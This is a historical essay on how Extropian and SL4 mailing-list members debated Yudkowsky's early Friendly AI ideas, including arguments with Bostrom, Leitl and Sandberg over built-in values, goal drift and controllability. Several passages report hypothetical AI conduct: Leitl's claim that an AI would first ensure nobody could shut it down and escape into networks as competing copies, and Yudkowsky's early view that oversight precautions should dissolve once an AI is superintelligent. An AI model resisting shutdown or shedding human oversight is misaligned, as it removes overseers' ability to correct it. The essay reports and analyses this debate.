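# How transhumanists and AGI builders reacted to early Friendly AI proposals

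## The mailing lists and the idea of Friendly AI

Friendly AI is a project to design artificial intelligence whose goals benefit people, even if the AI becomes far more intelligent than its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who had earlier opposed building values into machines, named the project in 2000. The capital F marks a technical sense, in which "Friendly" describes what an AI does and doesn't imply warmth or companionship. The first people to judge the idea were transhumanists, who hope technology will take people beyond their biological limits, and a few programmers who were trying to build a general AI. They argued mostly on two email lists with overlapping membership.

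### The Extropians list

The older list grew out of a magazine. In 1988 the philosopher Max More and a friend, Tom Morrow, produced fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy*, a title they meant as the opposite of entropy. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, dates the email list to 1991 and the first conference to 1994, and says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. More and Morrow also founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, considers the mailing list perhaps the most important of the institute's activities.

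Bostrom, a philosopher who took part, remembered Anders Sandberg, Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. He thought the posts were very uneven in quality, but that the best were well ahead of anything in print. Other members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or some 45 messages a day. AI was one topic among several, including cryonics, nanotechnology, Mars, politics and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Technicians would scan a brain in detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the result as software.

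More's founding principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", the libertarian idea that good social arrangements arise without anyone directing them. He later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran his own company, wrote in September 2000 that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He was a critical observer. Some years earlier he had suggested on the list that compassion was an ethical universal, received some flames and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, and let his membership lapse when the free thirty days ran out. But more sympathetic observers described the same politics. Bostrom acknowledged the movement's early "libertarian flavor". Yudkowsky, who said in his 1999 email signature that he voted for Libertarians, listed "anarchocapitalistic ethics"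 among the list's favourite topics. In February 2000, *Deep Anarchy List* (Mann, 2000) proposed a new list based on a phrase that More had coined.

Extropians wanted every kind of technology to advance as fast as possible, and they saw governments as the main obstacle. Some were also relaxed about what might happen to humanity in the process. Goertzel quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and that this hardly mattered. Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and More wrote of a benevolent superman instead. Still, Extropians were an unusual audience for a warning about AI, because they already believed that superhuman machines were possible but were much less used to the idea that a technology might go badly wrong even if the state played no part.

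### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's main interest was the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good had set out the central argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a restricted list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky (1999) circulated its charter to prospective members in *LIST: Singularitarians*. The charter limited the list to practical matters and excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable, so members were not supposed to debate at length what goals a superhuman AI should have. Anyone who wanted to discuss these subjects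 was referred back to the Extropians.

The SL4 mailing list, short for "Shock Level Four", filled part of that gap. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first message went out on 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and he wanted a place for the most shocking material. Within weeks a member had forwarded a newspaper report on Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who warned that new technologies might cause something like human extinction. Joy proposed relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research because it is too dangerous. One member, Greg A (2000), replied in the thread *washington post article*. He proposed more automation, with some restraint on its growth, and recommended a voicemail service as a working example.

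A member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, says that SL4 grew out of the Extropians list and that its biggest topic was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Members wanted to know whether such a system would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The writer eventually agreed, but says that some people never did.

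On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Goertzel traced the institute's origin to discussions on the Singularitarian list and described it as devoted to "seed AI", an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly. SIAI existed to build such an AI, and Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence soon and hoped to write it himself. This makes the first reactions to his case for Friendly AI hard to compare with the reception of an outside critic such as Joy.

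### The claim in four steps

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which is nearly book length, is the fullest early statement of the idea. Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. His argument has four steps, and a critic can reject any of them.

An AI that understands its own source code can improve itself by rewriting it, and each improvement may make the next one easier. It can also add hardware, and transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. Yudkowsky's one precedent was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat made of rules that could modify other rules, including the rules that did the modifying. He called it the first attempt at a seed AI, but conceded that it had no general intelligence. People on the mailing lists disagreed mainly about how fast a more capable successor would improve. A hard takeoff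 would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence within days or hours, while a soft takeoff would be a gradual rise over years.

An AI may be beyond correction after a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky therefore wanted designers to permit no unrecoverable error on the way to superhuman intelligence, contrary to the usual assumption that somebody could always shut down a first version that misbehaved. He compared the problem to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of cars will cross it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them fifteen-ton trucks. He thought forecasters who called a slow takeoff the conservative guess were reasoning like the accountant when they should have reasoned like the engineer. He also argued that if a traffic-control AI endangers a few million people and a superhuman AI endangers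 billions, a 0.1% chance of the superhuman AI deserves as much weight as the certainty of the traffic-control AI. He did not hold strictly to such arithmetic, but he accepted its general point.

The engineering argument does not depend on a hard takeoff being likely, although Yudkowsky wrote in the same chapter that he thought it was the most likely outcome. Someone who expects decades of slow progress can dispute that forecast, but to dismiss the precaution they must also show that it takes too much effort. Yudkowsky thought overdesign might take less effort than people expected.

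The third step concerns what such a machine would want. People are selfish, resent orders and tend to abuse power because evolution made them that way. An AI has no such evolutionary history, so it need not be rebellious or kind. Yudkowsky's standard illustration, which he recalled hearing in some form from Minsky, was an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Without needing any malice, the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky regarded this as a design error and thought it avoidable, because everyone who hears the story knows at once that the behaviour is unfriendly, and an AI that fully understood what people base that judgement on would know it too.

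So the makers have to design the goals well. Yudkowsky thought it nearly certain that programmers would make mistakes, and he wanted an AI that would help correct them rather than one that followed a list of prohibitions. It would treat its current statement of its goals as a set of hypotheses about what "Friendliness" really is, and treat what its programmers told it as evidence. His provisional definition of Friendliness was based on individual choice. The AI should cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do what people ask. The most ambitious version was the Sysop, a superintelligence that would control the physical world and enforce such rules everywhere.

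### Supergoals and subgoals

Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between subgoals and supergoals, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a commuter. A woman gets into her car to drive to work, drives to work to do her job, and does her job to earn money. Each of these is a subgoal, which she wants only as a means to something else. If she loses her keys, she takes the train and no longer wants to get into the car. A supergoal is the thing at the end of the chain, which she wants for its own sake.

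Value passes down the chain in proportion to probability. In Yudkowsky's example, one option is worth 23.75 and the alternative 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to the better option is therefore worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the difference shrinks to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35. Subgoals change in this way whenever the world or the AI's picture of it changes, while supergoals can stay the same.

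Yudkowsky blamed confusion between subgoals and supergoals for many mistakes in speculation about AI. If a machine looks after people only because that serves another goal, it will stop when a better means turns up. If looking after people is its supergoal, a better means gives it no reason to stop. This distinction does not settle the worry about goal drift, a gradual change in what an AI's goals mean as it rewrites or copies itself, because the rewriting may alter the supergoal itself. He accepted that he had to address this, and wrote that Friendliness had to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, world-view and philosophy.

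### The texts people were reacting to

Nobody outside the project had *Creating Friendly AI* in the autumn of 2000, so objections posted then cannot have been about that paper. The paper then in circulation was "Coding a Transhuman AI", on how to build a general intelligence that could rewrite its own code. Version 2.0a was rushed out on 18 May 2000, in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation. According to the notice posted there, Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* (2000), it was 179 kilobytes long. In September Yudkowsky took what he expected to be a short break from that paper to write a small companion piece called "Friendly AI".

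*Creating Friendly AI* took eight months. Drafts were on the web from January 2001, but the institute's site didn't link to them. On 18 April, Yudkowsky released an "open commentary" version to academics and futurists. His announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), gave the size of the new text as 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the parent paper. He asked readers to consult the FAQ before commenting, since the institute had already heard many of the comments they might send. In May he separated the text from the parent paper, and he released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001 with a set of guidelines for developers.

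### What the archives can and cannot show

The stored messages include names, dates and subject lines, so a reader can usually establish who made an argument, when, and what answer it got. They are a good record of disputes between people who liked to write, but a poor guide to opinion on the lists as a whole. Subscribers who found Friendly AI obvious or silly had no need to say so, and the count of 2,000 authors leaves out everyone who never posted.

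The record is also incomplete. The Extropians list was at first open only to paying members, who had no right to copy posts elsewhere, and nobody archived the early years. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reacted to this news by comparing the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The loss matters less for the Friendly AI debate, since the surviving messages appear to start around 1996 and the arguments over an AI's values began in 1998.

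Moderation is a less obvious source of distortion. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that advanced topics were preferred to rehashing the basics. If a basic objection fades from SL4 after 2000, its supporters may have changed their minds or learned that it was unwelcome there.

Most of the private discussion is unavailable. Members of the Singularitarian list, where the idea of the institute took shape, were told to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public. Some SL4 members later moved much of their conversation to live chat. Yudkowsky ended his 1999 announcement of the Singularitarian list with a standing disclaimer that, unless he specified otherwise, he was not telling his readers everything he thought he knew.

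## 1998 to 2000: Bostrom's request for built-in values and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Members of the Extropians list argued about an AI's values nearly two years before Yudkowsky named Friendly AI. In December 1998 Nick Bostrom, then twenty-five and a philosopher at the London School of Economics, asked for superintelligent machines with strong moral drives built in. Yudkowsky, who was nineteen and already planning his own AI, thought this would be a disaster.

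### No coercions and no lies

In September 1998, Yudkowsky put a version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" on the web that contained a "Prime Directive of AI", which was never to let an arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goal into the AI. He called such goals "coercions". His usual example was the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules meant to keep robots harmless and obedient in Isaac Asimov's stories. He complained that Asimov had taught everyone to think AIs need coercions to keep them in order, whereas Yudkowsky expected coercions to drive an AI insane.

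Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer, asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another mind would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied on 12 September that the directive might not be achievable, but that nobody should violate it deliberately. He reworded it as "no damn coercions and no damn lies". He said designers should triple-check the AI's reasoning about goals, make sure it knew it was fallible, and otherwise let it make up its own mind. Michael Lorrey then suggested giving the AI a single starting rule, to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky rejected this too, because he considered it coercion to give an AI any rule it couldn't reach by pure logic. He wanted no basic rules, not even one to serve the truth.

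Yudkowsky held a theory of morality that he called Externalism and summed up in January 1999. He thought questions of right and wrong were questions of fact, like the mass of a particle, and that nobody knew the answers yet. In his view, human instincts had no influence on those answers, so the true morality was probably as strange as quantum physics. Fun, fear and even the wish to survive were therefore poor guides, because they had evolved for other purposes. On 2 December Yudkowsky (1998) told another member, Paul Hughes, that he wanted "the real answers, not evolution's trick questions". He expected a superintelligence to find them.

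### The opening moves

Bostrom joined in on 4 December, in the thread *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, and denied that people know nothing about morality. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could write down many similar truths. If people already know a few such things, he argued, it is no longer clear that they should cause a Singularity no matter what. He felt pretty sure that waiting a year would be right if it greatly improved everyone's chance of living through the Singularity. He accepted that the human wish to survive might be an arbitrary product of evolution, but didn't see why that mattered, since the laws of physics may be arbitrary too and are no less real.

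Yudkowsky answered about three hours later and didn't fully accept even the torture example. He was at least 90% sure that such torture was "not right", and would cheerfully shoot the torturer, but he could imagine theories on which it was good. He mainly argued that the makers of a superintelligence didn't have to settle such questions. In his view, superintelligences would see whether the survival of living people was objectively important and would act to protect it only if it was, and nobody should want them to do otherwise. But he acknowledged that if superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and he knew no way to find out except to build one.

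In a message to Hughes the same day, Yudkowsky put the probability that the Singularity was a good thing at 98% and the probability that human awareness was a good thing at 40%, assuming in both cases that life has some meaning. He didn't propose to exterminate anyone, but he said he would defer to a superintelligence's judgement even if he knew that it would result in human death.

### "Exactly the wrong answer"

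Bostrom wrote that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should stop above some threshold of intelligence. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how much it cared. He concluded that builders should install strong moral drives and link them to a moral system that placed a great value on human survival. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this passage and called it "exactly the wrong answer".

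He began with the word "human", arguing that if designers defined it too rigidly, an AI that had to preserve humans might keep people alive for billions of years, forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He said he would prefer a quick death. Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December that the risk was slim and that good safeguards could reduce it further. For example, designers could add a clause that let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other rules. He also expected a superintelligence to work out what people mean by "good" and "right", and how they intend the words to apply, so designers wouldn't need to write a perfect definition.

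The override clause is the weaker of these replies. It might let trapped people vote their way out, but the AI would still have to decide who counts as a human or a descendant, which was Yudkowsky's original question. Bostrom's point about intended meaning is stronger, because a machine able to keep people alive forever could surely tell that nobody had meant this. But it might not care. Bostrom himself argued that a mind can understand what is good without being moved by it, and the same could be true of understanding what its makers intended. He planned to define a moral system that values human survival and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it, but he didn't say how to create that desire. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence, though his published work on the ethics of such machines came later.

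Yudkowsky's next reason was that any error in the initial values would either cancel out or amplify as the AI improved itself. If errors cancelled out, the AI would make the correct moral choices, but if they amplified, the result might be a world of "twisted, insane genies" who obeyed every order, or a hell that nobody could imagine. Bostrom accepted that a mistake might be the end of everyone. However, errors can only cancel out if there is a correct morality for the AI to converge on. If there isn't one, an AI that starts without human values has nothing to lead it to an outcome people would like, and the argument counts against Yudkowsky's design as much as Bostrom's. Yudkowsky partly admitted this. He hoped and prayed that the AI would converge on the correct answers, and had no idea where it would end up if it didn't.

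Yudkowsky wanted programmers to make an AI seek correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of answers. He thought an AI could go morally wrong only if its builders gave it a sloppy collection of unsupported and probably contradictory assertions, which he contrasted with "a tight chain of pure logic". But a chain of logic has to start from some premise about what matters, and Bostrom was asking where that premise would come from.

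Yudkowsky allowed that he might be wrong. He gave a 1% chance that coercions on an AI could bring about "paradise" when the alternative was extermination. Even then, people would have to ban the enhancement of human intelligence or put the same coercions on themselves. Lasting coercions on human minds would take "another factor of 100 off the probability", leaving one chance in ten thousand. He didn't derive either figure. If the alternative really is extermination, even a 1% chance of paradise looks worth taking. To reject it, Yudkowsky had to believe that a failed attempt could end in something much worse than death, so his case depended more on the story of the immortal, screaming humans than it may first appear.

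They also disagreed about delay. Bostrom accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb, but wanted as many precautions as there was time for. Yudkowsky replied that delay was always harmful, though how harmful depended on circumstances. In his message of 2 December, he argued that technical progress makes the world easier to destroy, until one person with advanced nanotechnology could do it, and that slowing down would prolong the danger without removing any of its sources. By March 1999 he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, but his most realistic date for a superhuman AI was 2020, so he concluded that people couldn't be choosy about the kind of Singularity they got. den Otter, a list member who quoted these estimates, drew the opposite conclusion and preferred no Singularity at all to one that left him at the mercy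 of posthuman gods. Yudkowsky's argument about delay is serious, but it doesn't show that the AI should be built without human values. A builder in a hurry could still include them, unless doing so took too long.

In December Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people might get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom answered that people should latch on to it before it picked up speed and try to get into the driver's seat.

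The sharpest disagreement was over whether to make superintelligences kind to humans. Yudkowsky said that doing so would be as immoral as torturing little children to death. Bostrom replied that even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, he would do it "simply because we want to survive", and he wouldn't vote for a policy of engineering humanity's martyrdom. He added that the universe has resources to spare, and that keeping people alive was sensible insurance in case human life turned out to have great moral value. The insurance argument is his best reply because it works from Yudkowsky's own uncertainty. If sparing humanity proved to be a mistake, a superintelligence could correct it later, whereas destroying humanity would be irreversible.

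Others took up the question over the next few days. John Clark thought it hopeless to hardwire actions into a mind far cleverer than its makers. Bostrom replied that he didn't want coercive measures, but values chosen so that superintelligences wouldn't want to hurt anyone. "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police," he said. Yudkowsky's word "coercion" therefore fitted the proposal badly, since it suggests a rule that stops a mind from doing what it wants. Another proposal was to keep many AIs in contained environments and repeatedly select the ones that behaved morally. Yudkowsky said he would prefer three million lines of Asimov's laws written in COBOL, an old business programming language. The economist Robin Hanson still saw some hope in starting with lesser AIs. He argued that superhuman AIs would evolve from them, so people might make the lesser ones moral and hope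 that their descendants inherited some of that morality.

### How much depended on objective morality

Yudkowsky's argument works only if an objective morality exists, a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover it, and that mind will then act on it. His essay from the same year, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), went a long way towards asserting all three. He wrote that truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". As an AI redesigned itself, goals without a justification would eventually disappear for good. He gave an 85% chance that there is a point beyond which this becomes certain, at least for AIs that humans could design. He claimed to know nothing about what would follow. If superintelligences needed atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead", but he saw excellent arguments both for and against each of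 those conditions.

On 4 December, Hal Finney, another regular on the list, asked Yudkowsky whether objective morality really existed. Yudkowsky said that the only honest answer was "I don't know", but that he hoped it did.

In February 1999, Yudkowsky presented a way for an AI to acquire goals without its programmers supplying any. He thought it did not require certainty that any goal has real value. Let *p* be the probability that at least one does. If none does, every action is worth zero, so the expected value of an action *A* is *p* × *V*(*A*), where *V*(*A*) is what the action is worth if something matters. When the AI compares *A* with *B*, *p* cancels out. If *A* is worth 10 and *B* is worth 4, the AI should choose *A* whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.001. It can therefore always act as if something matters, and its first task is to find out what. Yudkowsky called this an "Interim" goal because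 the AI would hold it only until it knew better.

Bostrom objected the next day that, without some prior knowledge of what is valuable, the search for objective values might itself be the worst possible thing to do, so the argument can't recommend it. He also held that a rational agent acts on the preferences it has, so an agent with no wish to look for objective values isn't irrational to ignore them. Someone who would rather play computer games makes no mistake in logic. Yudkowsky had a partial answer to the objection about prior knowledge, since he thought joy more likely to be good than pain. The objection about preferences is harder to answer, because the calculation applies only to a machine that already chooses by its estimates of objective value, and a programmer has to build it that way. Yudkowsky's AI would therefore have a built-in value, though a very abstract one. When Yudkowsky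 later gave his own fundamental value as "do what is right", Bostrom called it "entirely vacuous".

Bostrom had also proposed a way to test the disagreement. Designers would give superintelligences respect for human rights as a starting value, but leave them free to think about morality and eventually change that value. Bostrom argued that if an objective morality exists, the superintelligences would discover it and replace the starting value, so Yudkowsky should have no complaint. Yudkowsky conceded, "as a rational outcome of the debate, I'd be happy", but he still worried that a conflict between the starting goals and the AI's own conclusions might drive it insane.

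From then on, Yudkowsky mostly defended a claim about engineering. On 25 February he proposed setting aside objective morality and said that his case held regardless, because an AI could make choices without initial goals and would pay little attention to any it started with. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour is purposeful action, so an intelligent agent must have goals. He gave the example of a military commander who feels nothing but still knows that he wants to defeat the enemy.

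In *Comparative AI disasters*, written the day after he set aside objective morality, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs with nearly the same design. The one he assigned to Bostrom starts with the goal of maximising joy but no reasons for it. His own has reasons for its goals, spread through everything it knows. Both then redesign the part of themselves that handles goals. Yudkowsky's AI can work out its goals again from the reasons, while Bostrom's may decide that an unexplained goal was a flaw in the old design and drop it. This was an early and reasonable worry about goal drift, though he supported it only with a thought experiment. It gives a designer grounds for attaching reasons to human values, but not for leaving those values out. If morality isn't objective, an AI that sheds its starting goals could end up with any others, which makes the starting goals more important. Without objective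 morality, Yudkowsky could keep his engineering argument, but he could no longer justify telling people to be content with whatever the AI decided.

On 28 February Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't let selfish, badly programmed AIs of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity, because people might have intrinsic moral value. When Bostrom asked whether he felt the same about AIs of more than human intelligence, Yudkowsky said he was content to let those make their own judgements. He added that he would actively oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but that a mind intelligent enough to do so without risking a horrible mistake should be able to succeed despite his opposition.

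In a draft passage posted on 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky followed the same division. He listed precautions for an immature AI, including having a human look over any change to its goals, and instructed the AI to keep them for as long as it could. He admitted that this came close to an absolute command. He expected the precautions to dissolve once the AI became superintelligent.

### "Somewhat cavalier"

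The next clear evidence comes from the autumn of 2000, a few months after the Singularity Institute was founded. In a joking thread about Yudkowsky, Spike Jones said that nanotechnology's advocates always mentioned safeguards when they spoke in public, and asked what the institute's equivalent was. He described the question as semi-serious. Brian Atkins, one of the institute's founders, replied on 6 November that the work was still conceptual and that a paper on safety would probably appear relatively soon. The plans didn't include an "off switch" at that point.

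Yudkowsky answered three and a half hours later. He was still writing the companion piece "Friendly AI", and had realised that he "used to be somewhat cavalier" about the issue. He explained that he had mostly taken objective morality "as the default assumption", and had still been thinking about Friendly AI in terms of good and bad. He wrote that he had since got over this and could now phrase everything strictly in terms of cause and effect. Jones told him that no apology was necessary.

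The message is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believed he had given up, and it conflicts with his claim of February 1999 that objective morality made no difference to his case. It is less useful for explaining how he changed his mind. He named no argument or person, so it doesn't show that Bostrom persuaded him. He also gave no date, but the change probably happened between March 1999, when he still expected an AI's precautions to dissolve once it became superintelligent, and September 2000, when he started to write "Friendly AI".

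Yudkowsky's later recollections are more detailed, but he wrote them after he had changed his mind. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a post he published in 2008, describes a younger self he calls "Eliezer1997", who believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. After some debate, this younger self devised a supposedly formal argument that one could always assume life has meaning, and so ignore the cases in which superintelligences felt no compulsion to do anything. The older Yudkowsky traced the mistake to an unexamined step that equated "right" with a "universally compelling argument", one that would move any mind regardless of what it wanted. Ten years earlier, Bostrom had challenged nearly the same step with his remark about intelligent and wicked people.

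The archived messages closely match this account of the formal argument, which is the calculation in which *p* cancels out. They don't quite match the certainty Yudkowsky remembered. In 1998 he told Finney that he didn't know whether objective morality existed, and told Bostrom that there would be a real problem if superintelligences weren't bound by it. He planned his AI as if he were certain, which may be why he remembered it that way. He later told readers on his home page to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or before as the work of a different person with the same name.

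Yudkowsky's later recollections and his messages from the time also differ on when his change of mind was complete. In November 2000 he wrote as though he had already abandoned the old assumption, but in his autobiographical posts of 2008 he dated the decisive break with his earlier thinking to around 2003.

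## 2000 to 2001: Objections that Friendly AI was impossible or premature

In September 2000, while Yudkowsky was starting to write "Friendly AI", members of the Extropians list argued for weeks over whether anyone could build a friendly AI. On 5 September a member posting as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly, and supposed that a superior mind would resent people for bringing it their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky replied that an evolved human would feel that way, but that human intuitions about goals were no guide to a superintelligence. His default scenario was now that all supergoals were ultimately arbitrary, in which case the AI should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

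This was too hasty, because an AI with arbitrary goals has no more reason to obey people than to ignore them, unless someone has already made obedience one of its goals. Yudkowsky put it better the next day, saying that people could choose the supergoals of a very intelligent AI but not its subgoals, so they could tell it what to do but not how. He complained that nobody else in the discussion distinguished between the two. His most persistent critic, Eugene Leitl, doubted that the distinction would help, because he didn't believe that chosen goals would survive.

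### Leitl's argument from evolution

Leitl, who posted from a university address in Munich, hoped that people might eventually keep up with AI by uploading their minds. He agreed with Yudkowsky that superhuman AI was possible and could end humanity, but he denied that anyone could make it friendly. He gave his reasons over many messages, mostly in the thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?", and they form a five-step argument.

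Leitl began by claiming that people can't write an AI by hand. On 26 September he compared the task to scientific computing, where a small engine, a few per cent of the whole, repeatedly processes a large amount of data. A programmer can write the engine in a text editor, but nobody can type in the data, which contains most of the "magic". He saw only two realistic ways to get such data for an AI: scanning an animal's brain, or using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to many candidate designs, tests the results and copies the best ones with further changes. He thought even large groups of programmers weren't smart enough to codify everything explicitly, as the Cyc project was trying to do.

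Second, Leitl expected the first AI in a computer network to spread like a worm, leaving slightly altered copies of itself everywhere. Software copies itself much faster than anyone can build computers, even with nanotechnology, so the copies would run short of hardware at once. For example, a program that doubled every minute would fill a million computers in about twenty minutes, though these figures are not Leitl's. On 29 September he said that Darwinian evolution has only two premises, imperfect replication and limited resources, and that they apply to any material, biological or not.

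Under these conditions, the copies that grow fastest crowd out the others, and being kind to people doesn't get a copy any more hardware. Early in the thread, Leitl explained that agents under selection still learn to cooperate if they meet repeatedly, recognise one another and benefit measurably from the exchange. But he thought a superintelligence would benefit from people about as much as people benefit from an ant colony under a tree three streets away.

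The fourth step in the argument is that people have nothing to offer a superhuman AI, because it could get anything it wanted without their help. When another member, J. R. Molloy, pointed out that clever poor people often work for stupid rich ones, Leitl asked, "Do you work for rabbits? For daisies?"

In January 2001, in the thread "DiscoveryCh - AI", Leitl made his fullest argument that "a useful AI is uncontrollable". Robin Hanson had suggested ways to tax AIs, and Leitl replied that a tax collector has to be able to punish, and that an AI's first precaution would be to make sure nobody could shut it down. He granted that an AI people could control would be good for sorting rubbish, delivering goods, tidying the house and driving a car. But people want an advanced intelligence, he had argued in September 2000, because they can't predict what it will come up with, and if they could, a simple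 algorithm would do the job.

The steps are less closely connected than Leitl made them sound. Even if engineers had to evolve the first AI, the finished AI might not keep evolving. The fourth step assumes that an AI would help people only in return for something. An AI whose supergoal was to help people would need nothing in return, so this step works only if selection has already removed that supergoal. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claims that people must breed an AI and that its copies will compete.

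### Whether design could replace mutation

Yudkowsky addressed the first of these claims in the thread "Earthweb from transadmin". The thread was named after Earthweb, an alternative to superintelligent AI that a member, Alex Bokov, considered easier to achieve and friendly to human goals by definition. On 18 September Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, responded to Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for superintelligence by demanding proof that a growing AI would keep to its constraints at every stage. He asked how one piece of code could formally predict what another would do in all circumstances, how human programmers could build a seed AI without evolutionary algorithms, and what would stop self-copying programs from arising inside it.

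Yudkowsky replied twelve hours later that he wasn't proposing to make any formal predictions. He said he couldn't predict the molecular behaviour of a skyscraper but could still tell a skyscraper from a hut. He called evolution "the degenerate case of intelligent design in which intelligence equals zero". A seed AI could test millions of intelligent changes to itself, so he saw no reason for it to test millions of random ones.

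Matt Gingell, another member, pointed out in response that evolution is interesting as a way to start precisely because it doesn't assume you already have an intelligent machine. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence comes in degrees and that designers can use even a little of it. For example, a program that varies meaningful features of a design already does better than one that varies raw data. This is a fair answer in principle, but it didn't explain how to get from such a program to a seed AI. Samantha Atkins thought that evolutionary methods would be essential for many subsystems, especially the senses, and asked whether Yudkowsky really planned to program those from scratch with "a company of master-hackers". On 2 October, the institute's co-founder Brian Atkins told Leitl that the institute had no plans to use evolutionary programming and should worry him less than other AI builders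 such as Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel.

Anders Sandberg challenged the first step of Leitl's argument more effectively than Yudkowsky had. In the thread "Keeping AI at bay", on 1 May 2001, Leitl described a scenario in which hardware improved much faster than software, filling the world with powerful, badly used computers. Someone would then breed a program that used them well, and it would escape into the network. Sandberg asked why the improvement should be sudden. Leitl admitted that he had assumed this without saying so, and pointed to experiments in which evolutionary algorithms had configured reprogrammable chips in compact ways that humans found hard to understand.

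Sandberg replied that evolutionary algorithms are excellent for specialised modules but poor at complex or ill-defined problems. Leitl was counting on evolving the rules of mutation to produce runaway improvement, but Sandberg had tried to evolve them and found it very hard. Sandberg also saw no evidence that a large amount of computing power would produce intelligence without better algorithms. Leitl largely conceded, saying that nobody yet had "real evolutionary algorithms", only toy populations with fixed rules of mutation, and that getting past the barrier might take several decades of hard work.

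Leitl was confident that AI would come from a technique that he himself said did not yet work. But he was right about the data. Developers made the large AI models of the 2020s by training neural networks on enormous quantities of text and other material, not by writing them line by line or breeding them. Molloy had mentioned neural networks in September 2000, citing two authors who thought massively parallel ones were the most promising route, but neither Leitl nor Yudkowsky based his case on them.

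### Competing copies or a single organism

Yudkowsky had a stronger reply to the claim about copies. Leitl believed that one AI would improve itself first, wipe out its competitors, and then split into many kinds, a process he called "radiation". On 27 September Yudkowsky asked what supergoal would lead an AI to split into rival kinds, since doing so wouldn't serve friendliness, personal survival or happiness. He thought it plausible only for an AI with an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense.

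Damien Broderick noticed two hidden premises: either superintelligences would never choose to copy themselves, or they would copy themselves without error forever. Yudkowsky said that both sounded more plausible to him than the alternatives. If the parts of a distributed AI used identical algorithms, they could disagree only about "the third decimal place", and could settle such differences by compromise or by flipping a coin. He thought such an AI would be more like a multicellular organism that couldn't get cancer than like a society. Perfect error-checking didn't look difficult to him for a superintelligence willing to use the computing power, and he argued that it could foresee and prevent any danger that people could foresee.

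Leitl replied on 2 October that nobody has to want evolution for it to happen, because it begins as soon as something copies itself imperfectly and resources are limited. He couldn't see how an AI that came from a Darwinian world, and was still surrounded by one, could leave it for good.

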